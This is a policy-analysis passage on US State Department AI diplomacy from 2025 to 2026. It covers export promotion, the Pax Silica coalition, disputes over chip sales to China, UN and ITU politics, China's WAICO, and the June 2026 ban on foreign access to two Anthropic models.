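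An earlier grant program was closer to ordinary sales promotion. In February 2026, State offered up to $200 million in foreign aid to help spread secure, affordable smartphones in the Indo-Pacific, according to *State Department Launches Edge AI Package Developments* (Quesada, 2026). The phones had to run Google's Android or Apple's iOS. The $200 million maximum is four times the Panama project's budget, for a product that covers only part of the AI stack.

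It is less certain how much of the promised money will arrive. State made the Panama awards subject to available funding. On December 3, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raised questions about how the United States would finance and monitor that project and a proposed $250 million fund.

### Getting allies to adopt similar export controls

Pax Silica could also serve the AI Action Plan's aim of aligning allies' export controls with American ones, but that was not its stated purpose at first. In December 2025 Helberg described it as cooperation among members and said it was not meant to penalize outsiders such as China.

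The coalition moved closer to the plan's aim in November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the unauthorized transfer and misuse of sensitive technology. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*).

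So the declaration provides a place to negotiate common controls, but the controls would have to come later. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica by June but was not among the ten. Its absence is significant because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

Membership also does not protect a country from American controls. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration. In the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed it among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk that chips sold there would be diverted to someone else, and imposed the new license requirement. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt for their own chips if they meet reporting rules, so an American cloud provider can equip a data center in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can. This may help the consortia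 in Commerce's program, but it makes it harder for State to make its case to a partner that has signed everything Washington asked it to.

### The dispute over chip sales to China

State has also had to defend sales to China, whose influence the export program is meant to reduce. In December 2025, Helberg supported the administration's decision to approve some Nvidia AI chip exports to the country, in a discussion that included the H200 series. He said that winning the AI race required "the best innovation and the most diffusion". He acknowledged that spreading American technology creates more competition, but said the administration had "struck the right balance".

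The main objection to selling advanced chips to China is that Chinese companies need them to train AI models and run them for customers, so each sale can help those companies compete for the foreign buyers State is trying to win. The sales may also weaken State's position with allies. A Dutch or Japanese minister could ask why companies there should give up Chinese orders for chipmaking equipment while Nvidia sells chips to China.

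The administration has since acted on part of this reasoning. Commerce's November 2026 rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models on American chips.

Helberg's position can be partly reconciled with the rule. When a Chinese company applies to buy chips directly, officials can examine the buyer and limit the quantity, whereas computing power rented abroad is harder to trace. But a chip in a Chinese data center can train the same models as a rented one, so the case for direct sales depends on how strictly the reviewing agencies, including State, limit the licenses.

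## How State counters Chinese influence and foreign limits on American AI

In international organizations, State Department diplomats oppose global rules for AI and compete with China over technical standards and leadership posts. American embassies argue against foreign laws that would keep American suppliers out. The embassies' job became harder in June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two of the most advanced American models.

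### Who represents the United States

The Action Plan objects to AI governance efforts in six named bodies. None of these bodies can impose a general AI law on its members, and State represents the United States in only some of them.

| Body | What it can decide | Who represents the United States |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Resolutions, which rarely bind members; new panels and forums | State, through the US Mission to the UN |
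| OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies | Recommendations by consensus, such as its AI principles | State, through a mission in Paris |
| G7 and G20 | Leaders' declarations, by consensus | The White House, with State and Treasury |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Voluntary technical standards; binding treaties on radio spectrum | State, with experts from Commerce and the telecommunications regulator |
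| ICANN, a nonprofit corporation | Policies for internet names and addresses; governments only advise | Commerce |

State leads at the ITU because its members are governments. Engineers write many other standards in private organizations such as ISO, where a private American institute holds the US seat. NIST, part of Commerce, coordinates the federal government's standards experts. In an ITU dispute over facial recognition, for example, a NIST scientist might show that a proposed accuracy test is flawed, and State's diplomats would then look for other governments willing to oppose the test.

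A voluntary standard can determine who wins a contract. Suppose the ITU adopted a standard for surveillance cameras that specified the data format one Chinese manufacturer already used. That company could sell its existing product immediately, while its competitors redesigned theirs or paid for patents. A ministry with few engineers might copy the standard into its tender. World Trade Organization rules add to this effect by generally requiring members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

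Declarations have a less direct effect. If most governments have endorsed "digital sovereignty", a minister can cite the phrase to defend a law that keeps citizens' records on local servers. Such a law hurts an American company that sells cloud services from abroad much more than it hurts a company like Huawei that sells equipment for local data centers.

### The American and Chinese plans of July 2025

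China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on July 26, 2025, three days after the American plan. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* compared the two. The American plan covers domestic industry as well as exports and security, whereas China's thirteen points deal almost entirely with international cooperation. China presents AI as a means of economic development and emphasizes each state's right to control its own technology. Iria Puyosa, a contributor, expected this to appeal to developing countries, which might find the American aim of market dominance confrontational.

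Kenton Thibaut, the think tank's China specialist, also saw a difference in how the two countries treat partners. China has spent years building coalitions of developing countries that vote with it at the UN. Huawei sells those countries ready-made "AI in a Box" systems, often with financing and training. Thibaut thought the American plan mostly treats partners as customers or obstacles. Thibaut welcomed the plan's aim of countering China in international bodies but doubted that State could achieve it while cutting staff who knew those bodies well.

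The comparison may be too favorable to China, because China's plan was about cooperation, while the American plan also had to deal with factories and power lines at home. Thibaut's doubt about staffing is harder to reject, because State dismissed many of the cyberspace bureau's country and regional specialists that month.

### The UN's AI panel

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created by consensus a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The American delegate let the resolution pass without a vote, but demanded one that day on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

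The United States took a harder line in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the experts. Lauren Lovelace of the US Mission called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and requested a recorded vote. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay also voted against them. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

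The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, but it cannot regulate anyone. The American objection makes more sense as an attempt to stop the UN from moving toward regulation later. That attempt failed, as the experts began their three-year term and the Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July. The vote also showed that even close allies disagreed with Washington. China's delegate asked the panel at the session to make help for developing countries a core issue.

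### The ITU conference in Doha

The United States had more success in the election for secretary-general of the ITU, whose members meet every four years to elect its leaders and set its work program. In Doha in November 2026, they re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American whom the United States had sponsored. She ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

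Her position gives the United States limited control, because the secretary-general carries out policies that member states choose. China kept its seat on the 48-member Council, which governs the ITU between conferences. A Chinese official, Cheng Jianjun, also won a second term on the board that interprets the radio rules and is due to chair it in 2027. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, claims that China has led the writing of international standards in several key areas (*中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国*, 2026).

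*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the governments agreed to promote secure, interoperable AI systems, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. Both Washington and Beijing could accept wording this broad. The commercial consequences will depend on the technical groups that turn it into specifications, and a delegation to those groups needs engineers and diplomats who attend year after year.

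Governments also disagreed in Doha about the ITU's role in running the internet, with some proposals that would have involved it more deeply in internet addresses and security. This matters to Washington because each government has a vote at the ITU but can only advise ICANN. The United States refused to sign the treaty that came out of a similar dispute in 2012. The ITU's closing announcement does not explain how the members settled the new proposals, and only authorized users can open the provisional text, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. It is therefore too early to call the conference an American success on anything except the election.

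### China's rival organization

China has also founded an organization outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. It had 38 members by August 19, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

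Any state may join WAICO. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European office that follows Chinese standardization, describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's priorities are to train people in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. The matching service would compete with Commerce's menu of packages and State's concierge. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping separately promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system.

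SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. WAICO was still choosing its leaders in August, and joining commits a government to little, so its membership is no better a measure of influence than Pax Silica's. Still, WAICO's appeal to some members is easy to understand. Founding members Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil all fall under Commerce's November chip rule, so their officials may compare an American restriction with a Chinese offer of training.

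State responded by drafting a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, an American text. The draft warned that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organization, according to Fortune's *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post noted that Kazakhstan, a possible source of critical minerals, had already joined both. Later in August, the Egyptian outlet Al Manassa reported that State had not sent the letter.

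A coalition that shares information about sensitive supply chains has some reason to exclude China's partners. But the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who supports Pax Silica, questioned the ultimatum in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026). He argued that many governments already fear depending on the United States and cannot be sure that President Trump's policies will last. The threat would also be less effective against some countries than others. Japan would lose a great deal if excluded, but a poorer country that mainly wants training might decide that WAICO offers it more.

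### Helberg on global AI rules

Jacob Helberg said at an Atlantic Council event on June 1, 2026, that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. The administration was discussing such cooperation but had not decided what form it should take.

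The case for this position is that a global framework could slow American companies down and would be hard to change once nearly 200 governments had agreed to it. Many of those countries have no major AI developer, so a bad rule would do them little harm. China and Russia would also help write the framework. Cooperation on a specific threat avoids many of these problems because a few countries can share information about a cyberattack without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

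Trisha Ray, another Atlantic Council contributor, made the main counterargument. The United States has long benefited from its ability to set the agenda in international bodies and keep some subjects off it. A delegation that rejects the whole process gives up much of that ability, while Chinese diplomats continue to attend.

The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest that both sides overstate the immediate stakes. The UN panel cannot regulate, the ITU's AI standards are voluntary, and China could have founded WAICO regardless of how the United States voted in New York. The danger of leaving room for China is greatest in technical standards, because companies have to build products to fit them. The administration needs to take part in that work, and the executive order does direct State to promote American standards.

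The administration is also willing to discuss AI risks directly with Beijing. The two governments agreed to a dialogue after Trump visited Xi in May 2026. In July the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported plans for high-level consultations in September on the safety of the most advanced models (*Шанхайская симфония*, 2026). Washington thus objects mainly to large institutions that might acquire authority over American companies, and this position does not rule out agreements with individual governments, including rivals such as China.

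### Instructions to embassies

State usually acts in foreign capitals by sending cables to its embassies. Early in 2026, Rubio sent a cable opposing "data sovereignty" measures, which are meant to keep a country's data under its own control. Such measures may require an American AI supplier to build or rent a data center in the country or lose the contract.

A State Department cable of April 24 told diplomats to warn other governments that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were copying American AI through "distillation", according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can reproduce some of the other model's abilities at much lower cost. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Governments that believe the accusation may still choose a Chinese model because it is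 cheap.

Helberg made a similar case at an event in Brussels in April, saying that European regulation was driving American companies away and that the continent was falling behind in technology.

### The access ban of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing unspecified national security grounds. Although the order applied only to foreigners, Anthropic suspended the models worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month, according to *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The South China Morning Post reported that access was restored three weeks after the order.

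Helberg defended the decision in an interview with that newspaper (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). He said the administration wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, and had used the time to work out how to release the technology safely. This reason is serious because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. An ally could accept this reason and still object to losing access without warning.

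Many objected, and Asian technology executives used the disruption to advertise their own products. The European lawmaker Christophe Grudler said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was willing to use it. Aura Salla, from the largest group in the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could turn off overnight.

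The ban also strengthened the case for Chinese models. DeepSeek and several of its competitors release open-weight models, and a developer cannot take back a copy a customer has downloaded. Experts told Axios that unpredictable decisions about access were undermining American AI exports, and that Washington paid too little attention to the spread of China's open models (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)).

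### The "kill switch" cable

Rubio replied in a cable to embassies on July 16, the day of the signing ceremony in Shanghai. He told diplomats to reject talk of a kill switch and said the government had no "magic button". He argued that pausing "narrow uses" of a powerful technology, or asking for 30 days of testing before its release, did not amount to a kill switch. The testing request came from a June 2 executive order that asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for cybersecurity tests. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the ban.

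It also told diplomats to oppose two kinds of policy. The first was "digital sovereignty", which it defined as measures that restrict American technology companies' access to a market, require them to keep operations or data in the country, charge them fees for using telecommunications networks, or make them follow local rules on matters such as online content. The second was "AI sovereignty", a country's aim of controlling the AI it depends on. To counter AI sovereignty, diplomats were to argue that American products were the best available and that building a rival system from scratch would waste time and resources.

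The cable's argument about cost is a good one. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and a small country that tried would probably spend a great deal on a worse one. The cable is also right that some measures taken in the name of sovereignty have little to do with security of supply. A network fee, for example, raises money for telephone companies but would not have kept Fable 5 running for a hospital in Lyon.

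The argument about the kill switch is much weaker. The government may have no such switch, but a company obeyed its order, and the result for customers abroad was the same. "Pausing narrow uses" also poorly describes a ban on all foreign nationals that led to a worldwide suspension. The voluntary tests are different because delaying a release takes nothing away from existing customers.

The government withdrew only two models and restored them within weeks, so the episode does not show that every country needs its own frontier model. A ministry could guard against a repeat at modest cost by keeping a second supplier or an open-weight model ready for essential services. These are two of many options between full dependence and a national program, and the cable's argument about waste applies to few of them.

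Commerce's export program already allows one of these options through its exception for national champions, so diplomats who call local models wasteful may be contradicting their own government's offer. They could answer the fear of a cutoff more convincingly by promising notice and continued service. State cannot make that promise alone, because Commerce issued the June order and could issue another.
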